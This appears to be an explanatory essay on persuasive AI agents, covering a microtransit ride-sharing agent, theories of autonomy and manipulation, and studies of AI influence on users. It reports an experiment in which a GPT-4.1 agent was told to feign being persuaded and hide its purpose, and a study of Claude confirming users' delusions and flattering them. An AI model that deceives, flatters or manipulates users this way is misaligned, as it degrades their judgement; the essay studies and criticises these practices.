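# Trust, consent and autonomy in AI agents that persuade people to change their behaviour

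## What a persuasive AI agent is, with a worked case from public transport

A persuasive AI agent is an AI system that interacts with people to change their attitudes or behaviour. It might send a daily message to someone wearing a fitness tracker, talk with a smoker who has not yet decided to quit, or ask a passenger of a shared van to walk to a common stop. Most examples come from health, where there are too few human coaches to reach everyone who might benefit. The user or the public would usually endorse the agent's aim, but its methods raise difficulties. A persuasive agent succeeds when people do something they would not otherwise have done, and many agents get better at this by learning what persuades each person. Researchers therefore ask whether users have consented to the influence, what the agent may know about them, whether they have good reason to trust it, and whether it respects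 their autonomy, meaning their capacity to decide and act on their own reasons and values.

Information-systems researchers place these agents in a wider category called behaviour change support systems, a term that dates from 2010. Nabwire and Oinas-Kukkonen, in *Behavior Change Support Systems Research in the Era of Emerging Technologies*, repeat the standard definition: a sociotechnical system (people and organisations together with the software and devices they use) that serves to form, alter or reinforce attitudes, behaviours or acts of compliance "without coercion or deception". A dieting app that lies about calories does not meet this definition, even if its users lose weight, so one has to examine how a product influences people before applying the label. "Persuasive agent" is a more neutral term because it leaves open whether the means are fair.

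The framework also distinguishes three depths of change. A passenger who walks to a shared stop today because the app asked her to shows compliance (C-change). If she keeps doing it, her behaviour has changed (B-change). If she comes to think that a shared van is worth a short walk, her attitude has changed too (A-change). Compliance is by far the easiest of these to measure and the weakest evidence of lasting change.

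Until recently, most health chatbots picked each reply from a predefined set, which gave researchers close control but made conversations stiff, according to Fu, Burns and colleagues in *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*. A language model instead composes each message for one user at one moment, using whatever information it has about that user. In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) note that designers lose some of that control because the output is probabilistic, so nobody can read every message before a user does. Designers can only steer the output through the training data, the prompt and the facts they supply about the user.

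Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, compared the old and new designs. For four weeks, 54 people received a daily message encouraging exercise, with the type of message chosen at random each day. Some messages were fixed templates, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the others using what the participant had just reported about their day and their confidence. Participants rated GPT-4 Turbo's messages at about 3.8 out of 5 and the templates at about 2.7. The templates were also shorter, which may explain part of the gap. The study measured ratings and motivation, not steps.

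### Whether persuasive agents change behaviour

The literature is large, but much of it has not been tested with users. Calvaresi, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications*, reviewed 92 studies of persuasive health technology and found that 60% had stopped at the conceptual level. Some 36% reported attaining their goals, but most of the studies had no working system that could have failed, so this figure should not be read as a success rate. None of the 92 assessed long-term effects. Nabwire and Oinas-Kukkonen cite two longer trials with favourable results, a two-year randomised trial of a web-based weight-loss system and a twelve-month trial of a mobile one. Both tested structured treatment programmes for obesity, however, so they are weak evidence about an agent that adapts its appeals to the person.

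The counts look better for chatbots. Of 120 comparisons that Fu and colleagues collected, 98 favoured the chatbot, though only 43 showed an effect of moderate size or more. Only 14 of their 43 studies were randomised trials, and in ten the participants used the chatbot once. The evidence looks weaker when reviewers include only randomised trials. In *The role of Artificial Intelligence in interventions to reduce physical inactivity*, Harrison, Kirby and colleagues (2026) found 17 such trials, none of which used a language model, with 3,282 participants in all. They judged twelve of the trials to be at high risk of bias and saw no strong evidence of benefit, apart from a possible rise in step counts.

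*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial larger than those seventeen together. The trial enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States and analysed 7,711 of them over sixty days. One group received no messages. The other three received a short daily prompt from the same prewritten collection. One group's prompts were chosen at random, another's according to a questionnaire about what kept the person from exercising, and the third's by a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option works best. After a month the bandit group walked 296 more steps a day than the group without messages, and after two months 210 more, against a starting level of about 5,600. The 210-step difference was not one of the four two-month comparisons registered as the test of success, and none of those four reached statistical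 significance. Messages matched to the questionnaire did no better than random ones. Users' comments suggest one reason was that some prompts depended on pavements or stairs that the person did not have.

A larger deployment points to an effect of similar size. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a health app that sent daily personalised prompts to 84,764 users over twelve weeks. According to the report, these users walked 6.17% more than a matched group without prompts, or roughly 180 extra steps a day.

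Trials of language models have mostly measured readiness to change, and a person can become readier without changing their behaviour. Meyer and Elsweiler (2025), in *LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support*, ran a preregistered randomised trial of a GPT-4 chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change. Short conversations raised users' readiness to change, and the outcome depended on how people talked to the chatbot. Some cooperated, some reflected, and some arrived already informed. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) tested a chatbot on smokers, and its main measure, taken a week after the conversation, was readiness to quit.

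A study from the UK AI Security Institute came closer to measuring behaviour. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk with GPT-4o for twenty minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, against 59.5% in a control group who had chatted about hobbies. When the model had access to personal details, the share rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. These figures are self-reported, and the high share in the control group suggests that people define following advice loosely. More troublingly, the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the chat about hobbies. A designer who measures only compliance will not notice when an agent persuades users without doing them any good.

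Two hundred steps a day is a small change for one person. But small average effects may be enough for an organisation, such as a public van service, that needs a few more people each hour to do a small thing differently.

### The van service in Wilson, North Carolina

Microtransit is public transport in which small vehicles carry people from point to point on request. Wilson, a city of about 40,000 people, replaced its fixed bus routes with a microtransit service called RIDE, whose minivans hold up to six passengers. A trip costs $2.50. In *Prosociality in Microtransit*, Sundaresan, Watson and colleagues (2025) studied the service with its managers, drivers and riders, and designed a persuasive agent for it.

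The riders have few alternatives. According to the operator's survey, 86% have no car, 57% earn less than $25,000 a year, and about 60% travel mainly to work or to medical appointments. The service receives about 20,000 requests a month and turns down a substantial fraction of them during the morning and afternoon peaks. Yet the vans are far from full. They complete fewer than four trips per vehicle-hour, and only a third of trips are shared with another booking. The shortage is partly a coordination problem, because a van that drives down side streets to collect each passenger at the door has less time for the others.

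A commercial operator would raise fares at peak times to reduce demand. Sundaresan and colleagues reject this because a surge price amounts to coercion for poor people who have no other way to travel. It would also sort riders by what they can pay, which is a bad guide to whose trip can wait if, for example, one of them is going to a clinic. They propose treating riders' preferences as changeable and making them more prosocial, so that riders are more willing to accept some inconvenience for the benefit of others. A rider who walks to a point on the van's route saves a detour, which may leave time for a request the operator would otherwise have refused.

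To find out whether riders would agree to that, the researchers drew 32 people at random from 165 volunteers for five focus groups. Willingness to walk ranged from "a block or two" to "half a mile" and varied with health, weather and safety. Nearly half reported a physical disability. One had low vision, several disliked rain or cold, and one had a doctor's advice to walk more. Many dismissed the idea of a reward scheme; one said "kindness does not cost anything". Most were willing to share personal information through the app, though a few insisted that this be optional. Drivers added that the existing software sometimes sent riders across unsafe crossings. People may sound more obliging in front of their neighbours than they would be when asked to walk in the rain, so the sessions are better evidence of goodwill and its limits than of how far anyone will walk.

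### How the ride-sharing agent works

The proposed system is called Cooperative Adaptive Ride Sharing (CARS). Its prototype app groups riders with similar routes, computes a common route, and offers each rider the nearest point on it as an alternative pickup. If riders accept, the app shows them the walking path. If they decline, the van comes to their original address. The app does not suggest alternative pickups to riders with a disability. The learning agent, which the researchers tested separately in simplified form, has to work out how far to ask each rider to walk and what to say if the rider refuses.

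For the distance it uses reinforcement learning. A program of this type acts, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards the actions that have earned more. (The specific method, proximal policy optimisation, limits the size of each shift so that a few lucky results cannot overturn what the program has already learnt.) The agent sees the weather, sunny or rainy, and the time of day, morning, afternoon or evening. These make six contexts, and in each it suggests a walk of *s* metres. The researchers compared two rewards for doing so:

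- **distance only:** the reward is *s* if the rider accepts and 0 if the rider refuses;
- **distance and satisfaction:** the reward is *s* × *r* if the rider accepts, where *r* is the rider's satisfaction with the walk, and 0 if the rider refuses.

The choice between the two reward formulas is an ethical one. Suppose a rider always accepts a request of 150 metres and is content with it (*r* = 0.8), but accepts 400 metres only half the time, and grudgingly (*r* = 0.2). If the reward counts distance alone, the long request earns 200 on average and the short one 150, so the agent learns to press for the longer distance. If the reward includes satisfaction, the long request earns 40 and the short one 120, so the agent learns to ask for less. The second formula depends on riders reporting their satisfaction accurately. Both formulas also reward single acceptances. The researchers write of shaping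 preferences, which would be a change of attitude, but the agent maximises compliance with today's request.

Another version starts with a profile of the rider's age, gender and simple ranking of conditions, such as sun before rain. It uses the profile to estimate how far the rider would tolerate walking, and trains on those estimates before the rider first uses it, so that new riders don't have to experience its earliest mistakes.

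If the rider refuses, the agent asks again and adds a reason, which the paper calls a value phrase. Six of the eight value phrases concern people the rider might help (babies, children, senior citizens, ill people, people with disabilities and neurodiverse people), and the other two concern the benefit to the environment and to the rider's own health. Each phrase corresponds to one or more prewritten sentences, such as "You would be helping a senior citizen with their trip." In this respect CARS belongs to the older generation of agents, because it selects its appeals rather than composing them.

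A multi-armed bandit algorithm selects the appeal. It is named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds, who can find the best machine only by spending coins on the others. Here each appeal is a machine, and an acceptance is a payout. The algorithm keeps a running score for every appeal and mostly uses the one with the highest score, but occasionally tries another in case the early scores were misleading. In the Fitbit trial, Lee and colleagues had their bandit choose the option it estimated to be best in seven or eight cases out of ten and choose at random in the rest. After enough refusals, CARS has a persuasion profile, which is a record of which kinds of appeal work on a particular person.

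### What the simulations found

The learning agent made its suggestions to five simulated riders, not to people. The riders were programs built on ACT-R, a software model of human cognition that chooses the action with the highest estimated utility and updates the estimate after each outcome. The update rule is *U*(new) = *U*(old) + α(*R* − *U*(old)), where *R* is the reward just received and α, here 0.01, sets how much one experience counts. The five personas (competitive, individualistic, moderate, prosocial and altruistic) follow research on social value orientation, which is how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others.

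What a persona gains from each answer comes from a formula that the researchers wrote:

- accepting yields (1/*a*) × *o* × *p* × *m* × (1 − *u*);
- refusing yields *a* × (1 − *o*) × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*) × *u*.

Here *a* is how far the walk exceeds what the persona tolerates, *o* is its interest in others' outcomes, *p* is its prosociality, *m* is its mood and *u* is the urgency of the trip. Both *o* and *p* are 0.01 for the competitive persona and 0.99 for the altruistic one. For the same walk in the same mood, the altruist therefore gains nearly ten thousand times as much by accepting. The prosocial and altruistic personas accept almost everything, even when it greatly inconveniences them.

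The main result is that adding satisfaction to the reward raised the competitive persona's average accepted walk from 77 to 160 metres and its acceptance rate from 44% to 62%. Sundaresan and colleagues conclude that considering a rider's satisfaction leads even selfish riders to walk further. But their own sensitivity analysis shows a flaw in the comparison. The satisfaction model's learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) was 0.003, ten times the distance-only model's 0.0003. The table gives metres accepted, with the acceptance rate in brackets, and includes the distance-only model at both learning rates.

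| Persona | Untrained | Distance only, rate 0.0003 | Distance only, rate 0.003 | Distance and satisfaction, rate 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 73 (44%) | 77 (44%) | 177 (50%) | 160 (62%) |
| Individualistic | 95 (47%) | 96 (47%) | 128 (43%) | 194 (64%) |
| Moderate | 137 (64%) | 138 (64%) | 184 (63%) | 207 (73%) |
| Prosocial | 250 (99.9%) | 252 (99.9%) | 413 (99.9%) | 298 (99.9%) |
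| Altruistic | 250 (99.9%) | 251 (99.9%) | 372 (99.9%) | 299 (99.9%) |

At the slower rate, the distance-only model is hardly distinguishable from an untrained one, which suggests that it learnt almost nothing. At the faster rate, it gets three of the five personas, including the competitive one, to walk further than they do under the satisfaction model. But the competitive persona's satisfaction score is 3.5, compared with 7.8 under the satisfaction model, and the prosocial persona's score falls by almost half. The researchers considered satisfaction when they chose each model's settings, which may be why they kept the slower rate for the distance-only model.

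The learning rate does not explain all the differences between the two models. With both at the slower rate, the satisfaction model still gets 158 metres from the competitive persona, at 66% acceptance. When the models share either of these two rates, the competitive and individualistic personas accept clearly more often under the satisfaction model. At a third rate, ten times slower again, the individualistic persona accepts less often under that model (40% against 47%). These results support a narrower finding than the published one, which is that an agent that optimises only for metres can sometimes gain more of them by leaving people less content. This finding is perhaps more useful for ethics because it keeps that conflict in view.

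Starting the agent from a profile of the rider's age, gender and stated preferences helped very little. It obtained 73.1 metres from the competitive persona, compared with 73.0 for the untrained model, and slightly less than the untrained model from the prosocial persona. The paper calls this a slight improvement, but these results hardly support that description. The profile's weakness matters in practice because learning from scratch took 150,000 training steps per rider. If each step stands for one suggestion, Wilson's whole service would need seven and a half months to make that many, and they would all have to go to one person.

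The bandit did better at its own task, which was to recover the appeals to which the researchers had made each persona responsive. They measured its error by the Hellinger distance between the true shares *p* and the estimated shares *q*:

*H* = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have nothing in common. The competitive persona responded only to its own health. The bandit put 81% on health, 11% on senior citizens and 7% on people with disabilities, a distance of 0.316. It did worst with the moderate persona, at 0.604, where it gave 22% to environmental benefit, an appeal that persona had not been assigned any response to. These figures measure how well the algorithm guessed, not how many refusals an appeal turned into acceptances. Any refusal that did change came from a program set up beforehand to respond to particular causes. Finding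 out whether a tired passenger would soften at the mention of a senior citizen, or resent being asked twice, would require testing with people.

### The challenges that the designers name

Sundaresan and colleagues acknowledge that using AI to change what people prefer or do is ethically risky, even when the purpose is good. They say that consent and privacy need to be better understood to avoid violating the user's autonomy, and that trust is the more general challenge.

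The second prompt raises a question of consent. The rider has declined, and the agent responds by trying a reason that has worked on this rider before. A person who signed up for a van service perhaps agreed to receive suggestions, but it is much less clear that they agreed to let an agent try one appeal to their sympathies after another. The design also puts two people's privacy at risk. The persuasion profile records which appeals work on the rider, and an appeal can itself disclose that a fellow passenger is ill or disabled, in a town small enough for the rider to guess who it is.

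The researchers use a model from management research in which trust depends on an agent's ability, benevolence and integrity. In their example, part of benevolence is telling riders about all the relevant options, including the best ones, so that they can choose freely. The researchers want the agent to deserve riders' trust and to receive it, for practical as well as moral reasons. Riders who stop trusting the system may ignore every later appeal, even well-chosen ones, in which case the vans will keep turning into the side streets.

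## Persuasion, manipulation and the user's autonomy

Engineers call an agent autonomous when it chooses its own actions while running, without a person approving each one. This is different from the autonomy of its users. A highly autonomous agent can leave its users' autonomy intact, while a program with no autonomy can still damage it, as when a clinic texts the same misleading message to every patient. Both kinds of autonomy are involved when a rider declines the ride-sharing agent's suggestion to walk, which is her decision to make, and the bandit then selects an appeal that no designer chose for her. Responsible autonomy means that the agent uses its freedom in a way that respects her. To judge whether it does, we need to know what would violate a user's autonomy.

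Early guidance gave designers little help on this point. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reported a proposal to start from the Belmont Report, a 1970s US statement of ethics for research on human subjects. Under this proposal, AI that influences behaviour would have to bring benefits that outweigh its risks, distribute both fairly among users, and preserve users' free will. Designers can try to measure benefits, risks and their distribution. The free will requirement is less helpful, since someone who walks because an app made her feel guilty has still walked freely in the ordinary sense.

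### Accounts of personal autonomy

In a 1971 paper on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt held that a person acts of her own free will when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Gerald Dworkin used the same structure to define autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's immediate desires and to accept them, or try to change them, in light of higher-order desires.

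On this view, a persuader violates someone's autonomy by getting her to act on a motive she disowns. Suppose a rider dislikes how easily she gives in when anyone mentions children. An agent that has learnt this and mentions children to persuade her is using a motive she disowns. The same appeal would not wrong a rider in this way if she were glad that mentions of children move her. The bandit has no information on whether a rider approves of being moved by an appeal, so it cannot distinguish between these two riders.

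The difficulty with endorsement is that a sufficiently able persuader could change both what a person wants and what she wants to want, and the result would still pass Frankfurt's test. Frankfurt was willing to accept this. Dworkin was not, so he added a requirement of procedural independence, meaning that deception, manipulation and similar influences must not have produced the reflection itself. This requirement is sensible, but the theory cannot tell us what manipulation is if we must already know that to apply it.

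In a 1991 paper on autonomy and personal history, John Christman shifted the test of autonomy to how a desire came about. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her reflection must also be free of self-deception and of influences that impair it. A persuader then violates autonomy by using a process that the user would have resisted if she had seen it. Suppose the rider saw a log showing that the app tried appeals about the environment, then ill people, then senior citizens, and kept the last because she gave in to it. Some riders would not mind, and others would feel manipulated. A designer can ask people how they would react, although their answers will depend on how the question describes the process. Hindsight is also an imperfect test, because someone who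 has absorbed an oppressive upbringing may see nothing in it to resist.

That last problem is central for philosophers who defend relational accounts. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected many of their arguments in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). People learn from others how to reflect, and they need some respect and security to keep doing it. In the weaker versions, relationships matter because they cause or sustain this ability. Stronger versions hold that some relationships are incompatible with autonomy whatever the person thinks of them, so a contented servant who may never refuse an order is not autonomous. Under the stronger versions, a persuader could violate autonomy through its position, before it sends any message. Most riders in Wilson have no car. If a rider agrees to walk because she is unsure whether a refusal will count against her next booking, the operator's promise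 to come to the door anyway matters far more than the wording of the request. The drawback of the stronger versions is that they allow an outsider to tell a person who is satisfied with her choices that they are not really hers.

### Between argument and threat

Rational persuasion is the least controversial way to change someone's mind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines it, for AI output, as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It can involve emotion, since fear of a real danger is a reasonable response to the facts. A correct argument does not count if it uses technical language the listener cannot follow, because it gives her nothing to reason with and may only impress her.

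Coercion is at the other end, and works by making the consequences of refusal too severe to accept. El-Sayed and colleagues set physical coercion aside as beyond current AI, but an agent without a body can still threaten someone if it controls access to something they need. For example, "Walk to the stop or lose your booking" is coercive when the booking is for a ride to dialysis and the person has no other transport.

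Nudges can fall at different points in this range. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the term popular in 2008, used it to mean a change in how options are presented that predictably alters people's choices without removing options or changing incentives much. A map that shows how short the walk is would fit that description, and it gives the rider information she can use to decide. A preselected box that commits her to walking unless she notices it would also fit, but it relies on her not using her judgement. The definition concerns options and incentives, so it leaves open whether a particular nudge is manipulative.

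Manipulation lies somewhere between argument and threat. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it. The first operates outside a person's awareness. The second stirs up a desire or emotion that she notices but that pulls against her considered judgement. They also report the common view that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Real conversations mix different kinds of influence, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence on exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session.

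One cannot tell persuasion from manipulation by how well each works. Yu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Stock, Guerini and Pianesi asked people to imagine an emergency and tried to persuade them to push a bystander onto a railway track to save five others. The persuader was either a human station master or an artificial agent, and used an emotional appeal, a utilitarian argument or a lie. The argument and the lie both worked better than the emotional appeal. A system that learns only from acceptances will therefore learn to lie if lies are among its options. This applies even to the ride-sharing agent, whose sentences are prewritten. "You would be helping a senior citizen" is a factual claim, but the bandit algorithm scores it only by acceptances. A deployed version would need a separate check that a senior citizen is waiting.

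### Three definitions of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that works by exploiting a vulnerability in how the target makes decisions. They argue that the influence must be covert because a person who yields to a good argument or a threat knows what moved her, whereas a manipulated person does not fully understand why she chose as she did, even if she would defend the choice.

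An open guilt trip is a hard case for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Suppose a mother tells her adult son that she will be alone on Sunday, as usual, but that he must not worry about it. He sees exactly what she is doing but visits anyway. Most people would call this manipulative, though nothing in it is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could answer that the son does not see how far guilt has distorted his judgement, or that this is pressure and not manipulation. The first answer requires a broader meaning of "hidden", and the second excludes a central example of manipulation.

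Robert Noggle has defended a different account since 1996, in which manipulation is a kind of trickery. He assumes that beliefs, desires and emotions can each go right or wrong. A belief should fit the evidence, attention should go to what matters, and an emotion should suit the situation. On his account, a manipulator tries to make one of these go wrong by the manipulator's own standards. Lying is the case that concerns belief. The mother's guilt trip counts as manipulation on this account because she is trying to make her son feel guiltier than she thinks he should, even though he can see it. Warning someone about a real danger does not count, even if the warning is frightening.

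Noggle's definition has trouble with cases in which a trick improves the target's state of mind. Suppose a doctor who thinks a patient is too relaxed about his diabetes fills the waiting room with alarming photographs of unrelated diseases. The patient becomes exactly as worried as she thinks he should be, yet she has plainly manipulated him. Noggle can say that fear caused by the wrong pictures is itself a mistake, but then the fault lies in how the fear arose, and his definition moves closer to Christman's concern with history.

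Michael Klenk (2022) locates the fault in manipulation in the influencer's attitude. A manipulator wants someone to do something and chooses a method of getting them to do it, without caring whether the method reveals to them the reasons they have to do it. On this account, manipulation is often hidden because people who don't care about revealing reasons have little cause to be open. The definition suits learning software unusually well, because a bandit algorithm meets it if its designers gave it a target that ignores the user's reasons, even if it has no intention to deceive.

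Defining manipulation as carelessness about whether people see the reasons for what they do seems both too broad and too narrow, however. It would count a press officer as manipulative if she publishes accurate advice about vaccines only because it is her job and doesn't care whether anyone understands it, even though her readers can still weigh the evidence. It would also miss some manipulation by people who do care. A friend may care very much that you see the reasons to leave a violent partner, and might invent a story about a murdered neighbour to make you see them.

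Under El-Sayed and colleagues' working definition, output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade that person's decision-making. The influence need not be hidden or intended, so evaluators can apply the definition to text without guessing at a model's motives. But people rely on heuristics for nearly everything, including the decision to believe their doctor. Whether output counts as manipulative therefore depends mostly on whether it is likely to degrade decision-making, which again raises the disagreement about what a good decision process is.

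### A true message chosen because it works

Suppose the agent truthfully tells a rider that a senior citizen is waiting, and does so because this rider has given in to that sentence before. The rider can see the message but not why the agent chose it. The message is a hidden influence in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense only if concern for old people counts as a vulnerability, which is an odd word for a decent trait. Under Noggle's definition, the agent has not manipulated the rider if she ends up giving the fact the weight it deserves. Under Klenk's, the agent has manipulated her because it chose the sentence by its success rate.

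El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation. It can even be part of reasoning well with someone, as when an adviser reminds a person with a history of burnout why breaks matter. But they worry that it makes other techniques more effective, such as frightening a person prone to anxiety. Vonschallen and colleagues likewise treat knowledge of the user as a source of persuasive power, and cite studies in which messages tailored to a person's personality or politics persuaded people more than generic ones.

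A good doctor also picks reasons that suit the patient, such as mentioning grandchildren to a smoker who has them. She would not mention grandchildren to a smoker who has none, however well it worked. Unless someone builds in a similar limit, a bandit would switch to an irrelevant sentence if that sentence scored higher. Klenk's definition identifies this real defect in the design, though it seems excessive to say that the agent manipulates every rider who hears a true and relevant fact from it.

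### An appeal to guilt

According to research that El-Sayed and colleagues review, guilt is attractive to a persuader because it tends to produce agreement, whereas anger can provoke counter-arguments. The van app might write, "Yesterday a passenger missed her hospital appointment because nobody would walk." This appeal is open, and if the sentence is accurate, the rider has learnt something relevant about how her refusal may affect other passengers.

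If the app manipulates the rider, it does so by making her feel too guilty. The operator decided how many vans to run, and dozens of other riders also refused, so an app that leaves one rider feeling responsible for the missed appointment has induced guilt out of proportion to her share in it. Noggle's account explains this best. It also implies that a designer would have to check whether the message fairly represents the rider's part, as well as whether it reports the event truthfully. The agent cannot know that a rider should feel no guilt at all if the reason is a bad knee she never mentioned to the operator.

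### A second agent that pretends to be persuaded

People take other people's agreement as a sign that a claim is sound. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tried to exploit this tendency with software. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 120 for each of four conditions. In every condition, a persuader running on GPT-4.1 urged the participant to eat regular or balanced meals. In one condition, the participant chatted with the persuader alone. In the other three, a second GPT-4.1 agent, named Yuu, joined the chat as another target of persuasion, and its messages appeared on the participant's side of the screen.

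Yuu always began by raising doubts. In two conditions, the software changed Yuu's instructions at the third of five turns, and Yuu came to agree with the persuader. In another, Yuu stayed unconvinced. In that condition and one of the other two, Yuu first chatted with the participant for five turns about exercise, sleep or cleaning, whichever habit the participant had rated lowest. A robot icon identified Yuu as a program, but participants did not see its instructions, which were to help the persuader persuade more effectively and, during the small talk, to hide that persuasion would follow.

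After small talk, the converted Yuu moved participants' attitudes 0.625 points further than the unconvinced Yuu on a five-point scale, but a persuader working alone also beat the unconvinced Yuu, by 0.358 points. The converted Yuu with small talk was therefore only about 0.27 points ahead of the persuader alone. Small talk accounted for 0.425 points among participants who met a converted Yuu, so without it the converted Yuu was about 0.16 points behind the persuader alone. Neither the 0.27-point lead nor the 0.16-point deficit was statistically significant.

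The ratings of individual turns show the same pattern. Participants with a doubting companion were slower to accept the argument at first, and their acceptance jumped when Yuu gave in. The experiment gives good evidence that a sceptical companion hinders persuasion, but much weaker evidence that adding a staged convert works better than a persuader alone. The attitude measure also asked different questions before and after the chat, first how people usually ate and then how they would like to eat, so some of the measured change is the ordinary gap between what people eat and what they want to eat.

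However small its effect, the method is manipulative on all three definitions. Vonschallen and colleagues describe consensus as a shortcut that people use when they lack the motivation or capacity to examine a message closely. It is often a reasonable one, because a person who hears the same arguments and changes her mind has given some evidence that they are good. Yuu's conversion was evidence only that the third turn had arrived. The participant could not see this, drew a mistaken inference from it, and was the target of a method that would have run identically had the persuader's arguments been poor. Frankfurt's theory has more trouble with the case, since a participant may well endorse her new wish to eat breakfast. On Christman's, it matters whether she would have resisted on learning how the wish arose. (Whether telling her in advance would put things right is a question about consent.)

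### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

A participant who eats better because of Yuu has perhaps gained from being deceived. El-Sayed and colleagues separate the two sides of such a case by distinguishing outcome harm, which comes from what a person is persuaded to do, from process harm, which comes from how she is persuaded. Even sound persuasion can cause outcome harm, since good arguments for tracking calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Process harm comes only from manipulation. It is damage to a person's autonomy or to the integrity of her thinking, and it can occur even if the outcome is good.

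They argued in 2024 that companies had concentrated on outcomes, mostly through policies against content such as encouragement of self-harm, and should do more about process. Outcomes vary with the user and are hard to foresee, whereas evaluators can look for manipulative techniques in the text itself. They also claimed a widespread consensus that manipulation is wrong. People do agree that anything called "manipulation" is wrong, but the disagreement about guilt and persuasion profiles shows that they don't agree about the cases a designer most needs to settle.

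The distinction also assumes that a persuader is acting on the user, but evidence from ordinary use suggests that people often stop using their own judgement without anyone trying to make them.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

In the largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions conflict with her values. They define values as lasting principles that each person has to discover for herself, rather than passing preferences. Under this definition, changing someone's behaviour, losing a skill or deferring to an adviser is disempowering only if it leads to one of those three results.

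Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

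Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, in its own summary of the study, gives the rates as follows:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

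Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in less than 1% of conversations on software development, about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health, where most persuasive agents are used.

In a much smaller number of conversations, people appeared to have acted on the result. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their values. Some users in the latter group had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

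Most of these users had asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, or what to write, and they seldom objected to the answer. Where beliefs were at stake, Claude usually flattered users by confirming a theory they had proposed. Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated" but give up their judgement voluntarily, and that Claude goes along with this. That is right under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation, since nobody intended a hidden influence. It is less clear under Klenk's definition. A model trained partly on users' approval may confirm a theory because doing so pleases them, whether or not they have any reason to believe it.

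Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made inauthentic value judgements. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they had not found out that the beliefs were false.

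The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training as a stand-in for human judgement. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated several answers to each, and selected those the model scored highest. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so training with such a model would do little to discourage them.

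This matters for agents that learn from users' satisfaction, as the ride-sharing agent does under one of its two reward formulas. A rider who rates her satisfaction after walking in the rain is more like the users who had acted and regretted it than those who had just received a pleasant reply, so her rating is useful. A health chatbot that asks for a rating at the end of each conversation gets less reliable ratings, because its users have only just received its replies.

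The study has limits beyond its rough measurements. It covers one company's product, several of the researchers work for that company, and Claude models judged the conversations. It also analyses conversations rather than following users over time. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say whether the models, the users or users' rating habits had changed. The results also depend on which account of autonomy one accepts. A user who calls Claude "Master" and wholeheartedly wants to obey could pass Frankfurt's test, but a defender of the stronger relational accounts would see a violation of autonomy whether or not the user ever regretted it.

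### What the rules forbid

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans the sale or use of an AI system when all of the following hold:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision;
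- someone therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes significant harm to her or others, or is reasonably likely to.

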